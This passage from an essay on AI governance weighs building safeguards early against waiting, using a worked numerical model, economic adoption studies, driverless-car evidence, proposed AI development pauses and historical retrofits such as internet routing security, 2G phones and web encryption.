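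Their argument is strongest where people need permission to use AI. A hospital or benefits office cannot hand decisions to a model until its lawyers, managers and regulators agree, so institutional lag delays the harms as well as the benefits. Where people can use a model without permission, the lag delays only the protection. Premise 2 is therefore most worrying for consumer products and misuse.

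### What made some responses fast

The law that postponed Europe's high-risk duties also contains one of the quickest AI rules so far. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Legislators attributed the need for it to developments since they adopted the original Act in mid-2024, so the response, from those developments to the ban taking effect, spans at most two and a half years.

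Again, lawmakers already had a bill they could use, and this one had to pass before August. The harm was also easy to describe and had few defenders. They avoided waiting for technical standards by requiring "reasonable and adequate" precautions from companies whose systems could foreseeably produce such images. However, companies and courts still have to work out what those words mean.

When GAO reviewed the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, the agency had issued five emergency standards since 1987, and nobody had challenged any of them in court. OSHA had issued none since 1983. The mining agency regulates a single industry and must inspect every mine at least twice a year, so it already knows a good deal about a hazard when one appears. Its standards also face a more lenient test in court than OSHA's.

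OSHA can act quickly when it doesn't need a new rule. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. OSHA used this duty to cite Walmart in 2009, the year after holiday shoppers trampled a worker to death, although it had no standard on crowds. Companies can act even faster. After investigators linked diacetyl, a flavouring in microwave popcorn, to severe lung disease among factory workers, manufacturers improved their ventilation and used less of it while OSHA was still collecting evidence.

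In most of these cases, a general power, a staff of inspectors or a half-finished bill already existed before the particular problem arose. Preparing these does not require anyone to predict the next capability. But a general duty can be hard to enforce against new hazards, which matters for AI. OSHA has to show that an industry recognises a hazard before it can punish an employer for ignoring it, and officials told GAO that they often cannot do this when a hazard is just emerging.

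## When preparing early is better than waiting

Most safeguards are more specific than a general duty or a staff of inspectors, and people who build one early have to work from poor information. Whether they should still build it early depends on how much they would learn by waiting, how many model versions would be released in the meantime, and how well their first attempt would keep working as the models changed.

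### A worked example

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI safeguards.

Suppose that a new version arrives every four months, and that only the next twelve versions count, which makes four years. A safeguard suits the version its builders had in mind to a degree q (its "fit"), where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Each time a new version arrives, the safeguard keeps a share p of the fit it had left. Over n versions, the fit adds up to:

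total fit = q × (1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹) = q × (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

Let p be 0.9. A team that starts now knows little about what is coming, so its safeguard has a fit of only 0.5. The safeguard covers all twelve versions, for a total of 0.5 × 7.18 = 3.59.

A team that waits two years leaves the first six versions unprotected, but by then it knows enough to reach a fit of 0.9. Covering the other six versions gives a total of 0.9 × 4.69 = 4.22, so waiting is better than preparing early. If the team waits a third year, only three versions are left to cover, and the total drops to 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44, which is worse than preparing early. Even a perfect safeguard would score only 2.71 after three years, so no amount of extra knowledge could justify that delay.

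A developer could also start now and replace the safeguard with a better one after two years. The early safeguard contributes 0.5 × 4.69 = 2.34 over the first six versions, and its replacement adds 4.22, for a total of 6.56. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p.

| Share of fit kept at each new version (p) | Start now, never revise | Wait two years | Wait three years | Start now, revise after two years |
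|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 2.76 |
| 0.8 | 2.33 | 3.32 | 2.20 | 5.16 |
| 0.9 | 3.59 | 4.22 | 2.44 | 6.56 |
| 0.95 | 4.60 | 4.77 | 2.57 | 7.42 |
| 1.0 | 6.00 | 5.40 | 2.70 | 8.40 |

An early safeguard that nobody revises is better than waiting two years only if p is above about 0.96. When p is low, no safeguard lasts long no matter when its builders start, so the one built with more information is better.

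Starting now and revising later has the highest total in every row by definition, because its total is that of the two-year wait plus whatever the early safeguard achieves in the meantime. This assumes that the early safeguard does not interfere with the better one. If it blocks the revision completely, the team is left with 3.59 and would have done better to wait. With p at 0.9, starting early still has the higher expected total unless the chance of such a block is above 79 per cent. With p at 0.5, that limit falls to 56 per cent. Delaying the revision by a year reduces the total much less, to 5.50.

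In this example, persistence and the freedom to revise matter more than the start date. When p is 0.9, moving the start by two years changes the total by 0.63, while adding a revision to the early safeguard changes it by 2.97.

Faster replacement strengthens the case for an early, fixed safeguard only if each new version also changes less. Suppose versions in the example arrived every two months over the same four years, and each still reduced the safeguard's fit by a tenth. The early safeguard would total 4.60 and the two-year wait 6.46, so waiting would have a larger advantage than before.

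### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is that all twelve versions count equally, although some will do far more harm than others. If each version were 20 per cent more dangerous than the last, even the three-year wait would total 15.1, compared with 9.5 for an early safeguard that nobody revised, because most of the danger would come late. If instead the third version were ten times as dangerous as any other, the early safeguard would total 7.23, while the two-year wait would stay at 4.22 because it would miss that version. Software owners faced something like this in 2026, when disclosures of serious vulnerabilities surged within months of a single model's announcement. The best time to start therefore depends partly on when the harm is expected to come.

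The example also assumes that every safeguard is at least slightly useful, but a bad one can have a negative fit, for instance by reassuring people who would otherwise have been careful. The example leaves out the cost of building and complying with safeguards, and it assumes that they wear out evenly.

Finally, it assumes that time alone brings knowledge. With p at 0.9, waiting two years is better only if it raises the fit from 0.5 to at least 0.77. A team that learns nothing in those two years scores 2.34. Economists have built formal models of how people learn about a technology's harms, and their advice depends on how they assume that learning happens.

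### Two economic models of adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one, such as generative AI. At first nobody knows whether the new technology will prove seriously harmful, but society learns more over time. Waiting is valuable because, if the technology does prove harmful, some sectors that have already switched may be unable to go back.

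They found that adoption should be gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Counterintuitively, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful, but it also makes the damage worse for anyone who cannot stop using it. On these assumptions, the rapid replacement of AI models is a reason to adopt them more slowly.

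In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform rule across sectors helps but is generally not enough, because sectors differ. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarised the policy advice as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, showed how much such conclusions depend on the way regulators learn. If they can discover a harm only by watching people use AI, delaying adoption also delays discovering it. He found that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse that adoption later. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the paper, lists misinformation,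 disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

History partly supports this view. In a guest feature for Business & Finance, Gans recalled that Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that turned out to deplete the ozone layer. Both were useful, people learned about their harms, and governments eventually banned them. But a ban could not undo the lead poisoning that had already happened. Learning through use works well when harm shows up quickly and stops when use stops, but neither was true of leaded petrol.

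Both models are about how fast to adopt a technology, which is a slightly different question from when to build a safeguard for it, but they still help to sort AI risks. Companies can test before release whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, so they don't need to wait for an attack to learn about that danger. Loneliness among users of companion apps is closer to the case Gans describes, because it takes months of ordinary use to appear.

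Some releases are also harder to reverse than others, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. The argument for learning through use is therefore strongest for models that stay on the developer's computers and for harms that build up slowly, and weakest for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

### Driverless cars as a test

People have already argued at length about the early release of driverless cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared two policies. One let companies sell automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The other made companies wait until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer, which some people might consider nearly perfect.

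In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves compare an earlier and a later release of autonomous cars across 500 scenarios. In one comparison, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. Under the stricter policy, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. They account for 80 per cent of driving sooner, after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths in any scenario, although in some the two policies led to about the same number.

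The result depends heavily on the assumptions that even the earliest self-driving cars on sale are safer than the drivers they replace, and that the cars improve faster when they cover more miles. Each car therefore helps from its first day, and waiting achieves little. An AI safeguard that is better than nothing is like those early cars, but a new AI model is not, because releasing it can create a new danger.

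Kalra said the right moment to release the cars was probably somewhere between the two policies, not at the first opportunity, because a crash could provoke a backlash severe enough to stop the industry. At the time, her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

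Waiting for proof was also impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. A regulator who required such proof from test-driving alone before allowing any sales would have had to wait decades or centuries for the test fleets of the time to provide it.

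Companies took a different route from the two RAND compared. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that by December 2025, companies were running fully driverless systems mainly in commercial fleets, such as robotaxis. A fleet operator can choose the streets, watch every vehicle and take them all off the road, which a company selling cars to the public cannot easily do.

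The safety results for Waymo's robotaxis look good so far. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared them with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. In the other three cities it was lower, by between 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix.

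Waymo's own figures are even more favourable. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over 271 million miles. That is plenty of driving to measure injuries, but still too little to measure deaths. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance at the 2024 American average of 1.2 per 100 million miles.

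These results support starting small and expanding more than they support a threshold of 10 per cent, because nobody has tried selling barely safer cars to the general public. The IIHS figure also comes from one company. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, wrote that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

Other companies' records are hard to judge because an early safeguard has a gap. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a federal order requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes but not the number of miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Where the vehicles drive matters too. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas with a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, its driving shifted to busier areas, and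 the expected crash rate for human drivers rose to more than 30 per cent above the county's.

People who want to postpone a rule until they have better evidence still need to decide early what companies must record, or they may be just as uncertain when the wait ends. For example, regulators learn little from a company's years of driving if it does not publish its mileage.

### The case for waiting

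Some evidence supports Margan's warning that early rules can stifle a new technology. An earlier draft of Gans (2024) cited a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability law. Fewer patents do not necessarily mean fewer good implants, but the fall was large for a legal change that was only a possibility. However, product liability mostly applies after someone has been hurt, and opponents of early regulation tend to prefer this kind of remedy. Leaving matters to the courts can also create uncertainty that deters inventors.

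Adam Thierer, the critic of "upstream" governance, calls his broader case for waiting "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He thinks a government that tries to rule out every conceivable harm in advance will also prevent benefits nobody has foreseen.

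Thierer's approach of dealing with problems as they appear works for harms that people can see and then correct, which is where Gans's argument is strongest. In the worked example, it is right whenever an early safeguard has negative fit or blocks its own replacement, and regulators do write rules like that. It does less well when one bad version accounts for most of the harm, because the response then comes too late.

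Established companies may also shape early rules to suit themselves. They have the lawyers and staff to help draft the rules, and a requirement such as an outside audit costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a new competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", the term for this kind of influence. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's second essay on the subject, which proposed new federal legislation, appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

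Regulatory capture would do the most damage by making rules hard to change. A company that has built its compliance department around a rule, and watched smaller rivals struggle with it, has good reason to defend the rule after it stops working. But waiting does not reliably prevent this, because the companies that lead the market in three years will have just as much influence over rules written then. The risk of capture probably depends less on when the first rule is written than on who can amend it and how easily.

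### Collingridge's remedy

David Collingridge reached a similar conclusion in 1980. He proposed a way to act despite his dilemma, which is usually quoted as a reason for pessimism. He thought that forecasting a technology's effects was mostly hopeless, and that people should instead choose options they could easily correct later.

A choice is easy to correct if people find out quickly that it was a mistake, can change it without much expense, and suffer only limited damage before they do. The advice to favor such choices applies to the technology as well as its safeguards, and it matters most where lock-in is likely. For example, keeping a model on the maker's own computers is easier to correct than publishing its parameters, and a contract that lets a hospital change suppliers is easier to correct than one that doesn't.

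In the worked example, Collingridge's advice amounts to reducing the chance that the early safeguard prevents its own revision. He would accept a mediocre first attempt as long as its builders could replace it. Holden Karnofsky applies much the same idea to AI when he proposes that companies release rough safety policies and keep revising them.

Airbags show that a flawed early safeguard can be worth having if engineers keep improving it. Scanlon and colleagues recount that General Motors first put airbags in cars on public roads in the early 1970s, and that some early designs endangered certain occupants, such as people sitting out of position. One estimate attributes 320 deaths up to the start of 2009 to airbags going off. Engineers changed the designs as evidence accumulated, and the American road safety regulator estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017.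 Better testing might have prevented some of the 320 deaths, but if carmakers had waited for a design with no such risks, some of the people saved by the imperfect airbags would have died.

Collingridge's advice to keep options open means paying for spare suppliers, shorter contracts and repeated reviews. It also leaves rules easy to weaken, since officials who can easily strengthen a rule can usually relax it too. A company under commercial pressure may drop a safeguard and describe this as a correction. Where a single failure would be catastrophic and permanent, a safeguard that is hard to remove may be better, even at the risk that some of its details turn out to be wrong.

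### Slowing the versions

People can also try to change the pace of new versions, which the analysis so far has taken as given. If versions in the worked example came every eight months instead of every four, someone who waited two years would miss three of the twelve instead of six, and the total for that wait would rise from 4.22 to 5.51. When releases are slower, less is lost by waiting for better information, so it matters less when work starts.

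In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". His reasons against a pause included AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

In the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

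He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is close to the median time a model has held first place on Epoch AI's index. But it is only about a third of the four-month gap between versions in the worked example, and it applies to one company. Its competitors can keep releasing models, so a regulator trying to keep up with every company gains very little.

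*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay to Anthropic's training run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland and his colleagues thought this estimate slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it learns when the run begins. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

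The estimate of two or three days covers only how much later the capabilities arrive, and leaves out what Anthropic does for security in the meantime. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay could be well worth having even though the capabilities arrive almost as soon, because nobody can recover stolen parameters. The estimate is stronger evidence against the idea that such a delay gives legislatures or other institutions time to catch up.

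Amodei also proposed waiting periods, which Lifland expects to have a larger effect. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of both, assuming the rule applied throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research.

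| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians of wide distributions, from a model of events that have not happened. The comparison with the pretraining delay is more useful than the exact values. A short wait that recurs with every major model, and holds back work on the next one, adds up to more than a longer delay that happens once. The 14-day trial is also easy to correct, since Anthropic can lengthen or drop it after seeing how it works.

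Even the longer waiting period would give institutions only a few months, and the people who want to slow down disagree about how much time they need. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts such optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

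In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let governments slow the whole field. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Building them will take time, so governments would have to start before they know whether they will want a slowdown.

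## Why safeguards left out at the start are hard to add later

In the worked example, a late safeguard was no harder to install than an early one. In practice, other people have often built equipment, contracts and routines around a design by the time its weakness is obvious. This is the control half of the Collingridge dilemma, and economists and sociologists have explained in some detail how it happens.

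### Increasing returns

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. Nobody has a preference at first. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, all the other drivers join it, even if it is the worse side. A small reward for switching would achieve nothing, because no driver wants to be alone on the other side. Sweden changed sides on 3 September 1967, but only because the government made every driver switch on the same morning.

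Many technologies become more attractive with each new user, either because their makers learn to improve them or because users benefit from having the same thing as everyone else. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. *Path Dependence*, by Puffert, reproduces a small numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article on the subject. People choose one after another between two techniques, and each person's payoff depends on how many earlier people chose the same technique.

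| Earlier adoptions of that technique | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person picks A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person and leaves B at 4, so the second person picks A too, and so does everyone after that. If payoffs rise evenly between the points in the table, the first hundred people receive a total of 1,495 from A, but would have received 1,885 if they had all picked B.

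Now suppose B is a version of the product with a built-in safeguard, clumsy at first but better with use. A government could pay people to choose B until it became attractive enough without help. If it started at the beginning, it would have to pay the first twenty people a total of 63. If it waited until a hundred people had chosen A, the next person would get 20 from A and 4 from B, and the government would have to pay 54 people a total of about 435. The delay makes the change about seven times as expensive, although neither A nor B has become harder to build. Other numbers would give a different ratio, but the cost rises with delay whenever A keeps improving through use.

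Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets get stuck like this very often. If B will eventually be worth much more, its owner can sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. They accept that people regret some early choices, but they don't call a choice inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time, or if switching would cost more than it gained. They think errors that people could have recognised and feasibly corrected are rare.

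The best-known example they dispute is the QWERTY keyboard, which many writers describe as an inferior design that typists cannot escape. According to Puffert, they found the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Retraining everyone may not be worth such a small gain. Some safeguards probably stay missing for the same reason.

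Puffert replies that in most well-known cases of lock-in, people could not foresee the payoffs, so nobody knew which technique to promote. Safeguards are also harder to promote because the owner of technique B can recover its early losses only by charging the people who benefit, and a safeguard often protects people who are not customers or has no owner who could sell it.

### Compatibility with what already exists

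The need for compatibility can preserve a design long after the original equipment has gone. Puffert's example is the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the British engineer George Stephenson took from the horse-drawn coal tramways he had worked with near Newcastle. Engineers have usually thought a broader gauge would be better, but track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use. Companies building new railways also wanted their trains to run on neighbouring lines, so they copied the existing gauge.

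A company can replace its AI models every year without changing how they connect to its other software, so any weakness in those connections remains.

Nuclear power shows that the design preserved in this way need not be the safest. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's success largely to its early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy had chosen light-water reactors for submarines, so they had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors.

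Those companies then ordered plants quickly and with little information. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at fixed prices that made nuclear power look cheaper than it was, and they lost heavily on 14 of them. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), actual construction and operating costs for the earliest commercial plants became available only after customers had ordered most of the plants that exist today.

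Cowan writes that experts consider light water reactors inferior to other types. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) makes the stronger claim that light water blocked alternatives "that were both safer and more economical". That is hard to establish, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model of Cowan's that explains why the doubt persists. In it, people improve a technology and learn how good it is by using it, so neglected rivals stay less developed and less well understood. The history does show that safety played little part in making a reactor suited to submarines the standard for civilian power.

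Operators have since made light-water plants safer by adding emergency cooling systems and, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, better instruments and training. They could add all of these without replacing the reactor, but changing the coolant would have meant building a different one.

### Habits formed at the start

Organisations can become as hard to change as equipment. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that organisations keep characteristics from the period of their founding, an idea later researchers named imprinting. According to *Historicizing Imprinting*, he claimed that these characteristics can sometimes survive growth, new managers and moves into new markets.

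Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research on imprinting in 2013. Marquis (2019) explains in *Theorizing Historical Processes* that an organisation absorbs features of its surroundings, such as regulations, economic conditions and available technology, during a sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change. Some imprints have lasted hundreds of years. The sensitive period is usually the organisation's founding, but Marquis also counts major transitions, such as going public or changing the main business. On this view, an AI company's habits could also change, for better or worse, when it lists on the stock market.

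David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, suggests a reason for this persistence. He compares an organisation's channels and codes for sharing information to long-lived machinery. Staff have to learn these channels and codes before the organisation can function even tolerably, and one department gains little by switching to a code that the others don't know.

The evidence for imprinting is uneven. Researchers can trace founding habits only in organisations that left records, usually because they survived, and the claim that these habits last is limited to "some cases". This evidence supports setting up a safety team early, but it doesn't show that the team will still have influence ten years later.

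People also form habits around each new tool. Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, examined how users in three manufacturing and service organisations modified new process technologies after installing them. They found that users explored and changed the technology for a fairly brief period just after its introduction, then settled into routine use and changed little. Most research on innovation had assumed that people make such improvements gradually. In a companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, they describe the decline in effort after the first few months as dramatic.

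Problems that users have not solved by then tend to become part of normal practice. Tyre and Orlikowski found that later changes came in bursts, after something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. Orsoni's 1996 thesis, *Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments*, which Tyre supervised, reports similar patterns in European, American and Japanese firms and lists possible reasons. Managers want output, so they move people back to ordinary work. Team members get drawn into more urgent projects or ask for more challenging work. People also lower their expectations to match what the technology already does. Some changes have to happen together, so users save them up until an interruption is worthwhile.

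Orsoni cautions that the same history can look smooth from a distance and jerky up close, so the pattern depends partly on how long researchers watch and what they count as a change. Even if the bursts are real, safeguards can still be added late, though it probably takes an event to prompt them.

A new AI model could be that event. If a hospital has to test and install each new version, its staff get a fresh chance every year or so to add a check they left out. But if the maker redirects requests to the new model automatically, the hospital may never notice that it had the chance.

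### Internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. These announcements use the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, when far fewer organisations ran networks and their operators could largely trust one another. The protocol has no built-in way to check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

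In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. Engineers had known about this weakness for more than a decade and had designed secure versions of the routing protocol, but network operators had not adopted them.

The registries that allocate internet addresses began to offer a partial solution in 2011. The holder of a block of addresses can use a certificate to publish a signed statement of which network may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict it. In May 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recorded that these statements covered more than half of routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. That was 13 years after the system began and 35 years after the protocol appeared.

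A signed statement protects a route only when other networks check it, and many small networks don't, so signing half the routes gives less than half the protection. However, several of the largest carriers began rejecting invalid announcements around 2020. Smaller networks send much of their traffic through these carriers, so they get some protection without doing anything themselves.

The certificates confirm which network a route should end at, but not the networks in between. In 2017, engineers published a standard for signing each step of the route, but almost nobody uses it. Signing works only if nearly every network along a route takes part, so the first operator to pay for it gets almost no benefit.

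### Second-generation mobile phones

Second-generation (2G) mobile service began in Finland in 1991. A 2G network checks a phone's identity so that it can bill the right customer, but the phone cannot check the network's identity. Anyone with suitable equipment can therefore pose as a network. This matters more now that the equipment fits in a car than it did when base stations were large and expensive.

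Engineers fixed the problem in the next generation, 3G, which opened to customers in 2001. 3G, 4G and 5G networks all have to prove their identity to the phone. But makers kept 2G in new phones so that customers could still make calls where nothing better was available. An attacker can avoid the newer protection by getting a modern phone to use 2G. In 2024, British police arrested two people on suspicion of using a homemade transmitter to send thousands of scam texts directly to nearby phones.

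Old networks stay open because so much equipment depends on them. Card terminals, burglar alarms and electricity meters use 2G, and often somebody would have to visit each device to replace it. Some of these devices are themselves safeguards. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include a system that calls the emergency services after a crash. For years carmakers built this system to use 2G and 3G, so turning those networks off without a replacement would disable it. In Britain, mobile operators have until 2033 to close their last 2G and 3G networks.

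Even after a country closes its 2G networks, a phone that still accepts 2G can connect to a fake one, so phones have to block 2G too. Google added a setting for this to Android in 2021, and Apple made its optional Lockdown Mode block 2G in 2023, but most people have never changed either setting.

For more than twenty years, people have bought phones that contain the fix but still leave them exposed to the original weakness. Adding a safeguard to a new version protects people only to the extent that they can stop relying on the old one.

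### Web encryption

The web also began without encryption, so anyone on the path between a reader and a website could see or alter the pages. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, introduced encrypted connections in 1995, but for two decades mostly only shops, banks and login pages used them. In December 2015, about 40 per cent of the pages Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection. The share rose to 58 per cent by June 2017 and 81 per cent by February 2020.

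It had doubled in just over four years, across millions of websites with no common owner. Nobody would expect this from the mechanisms above.

Before 2015, a website owner who wanted encryption usually had to buy a certificate, prove control of the site, install the certificate by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the other steps. This allowed many hosting companies to switch on encryption for all their customers at once. By February 2020, Let's Encrypt was serving nearly 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.35 million.

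Browser makers meanwhile pressed websites to encrypt by warning visitors about pages that didn't. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages as "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. Google had also given encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results since 2014.

Nobody can say exactly how much each of these measures contributed, because they overlapped and the share was already rising. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance had also persuaded several large companies to encrypt more of their traffic. The technology had existed throughout the slow years, so its invention cannot explain the sudden growth. The main changes were that encryption became less of a burden for websites and going without it brought more disadvantages.

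Browsers had supported encryption since the 1990s, so by 2015 a website could adopt it without losing many readers. Adding encryption took longer where browser support was incomplete. Hosting companies often put many websites at one IP address, and Internet Explorer on Windows XP could not tell the server which site it was requesting before the encrypted connection began. Cheap encryption for small sites became practical only as people stopped using such old software.

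Encryption protects the connection to a website but does not show that its owner is honest, and fraudsters can get free certificates as easily as anyone else.

### Who has to act, and who benefits

The speed of these retrofits had little to do with how serious the weaknesses were. False routes can cut off whole countries, yet operators took longer to deal with them than website owners took to encrypt pages with little sensitive information.

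| Retrofit | Who has to act | Benefit to someone who acts alone | Who controls the default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for the end of a route | Address holders, and the networks that check | Some, once large carriers check | Nobody, though large carriers have influence | Half of IPv4 routes after 13 years |
| Signatures for every step of a route | Nearly every network on the route | Almost none | Nobody | Almost no use since 2017 |
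| Refusing 2G | Phone makers or owners | Immediate, but with a loss of coverage | Apple and Google | Optional setting since 2021 |
| Web encryption | Each website | Immediate | A few browser makers and hosting companies | From 40 to 81 per cent of page loads in four years |

A website that encrypts its pages protects its readers immediately, whatever other websites do. A network that signs its routes has to wait for thousands of others to do the same before it benefits, like the driver on the wrong side of the road in Arthur's example. Route certificates fall in between, and they spread faster after a few carriers made them worth having.

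Control of the default matters because most people never change it. A few browser makers could pressure every website by changing a label. No company has that power over routing, since each network's operator decides which routes to accept.

The 2G case does not fit this pattern as well. A phone owner who refuses 2G benefits immediately, and two companies control the software on nearly all smartphones, yet both have left 2G on for ordinary users. The difference is probably what happens to people who have not upgraded. Chrome's warning left the page readable, so Google could start with a mild label and make it stronger. A phone that refuses 2G may be unable to make a call, possibly an emergency call, where there is no other signal. Even a company that controls the default will hesitate to turn on a safeguard that breaks something people need.

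On this evidence, the case for starting early is weakest for safeguards that one AI company can apply to a model on its own computers. The company can add a filter for all its customers at once, as a browser maker can add a warning, so a delay does harm only until the filter is added. The case is much stronger for safeguards that many organisations have to adopt together, such as a way for AI agents from different companies to prove who they are working for. If those agents start doing business without one, each company will have to keep accepting unidentified agents until nearly all the others have changed.

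People can prepare for such a retrofit without knowing exactly what it will require. Netscape's first public encryption protocol had serious flaws, and browser makers have since abandoned it and several of its successors. When a browser connects to a website, the connection can use the newest method that both support, so engineers have replaced the encryption repeatedly without asking everyone to switch on the same day. For a time this flexibility created the same danger as 2G, because attackers could force a connection to use an older, weaker method. Browser makers ended that danger by removing the old methods once few websites still needed them.

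## Early safeguards that lasted through later versions

Web encryption is still in use but its original protocol is not, so whether it has "lasted" depends on what the word means. A safeguard may still be in place, still work, or still suit the technology, and none of these guarantees the others. For example, the American air-pollution duties that Marchant criticised stayed in force after a new ozone limit meant they no longer made sense.

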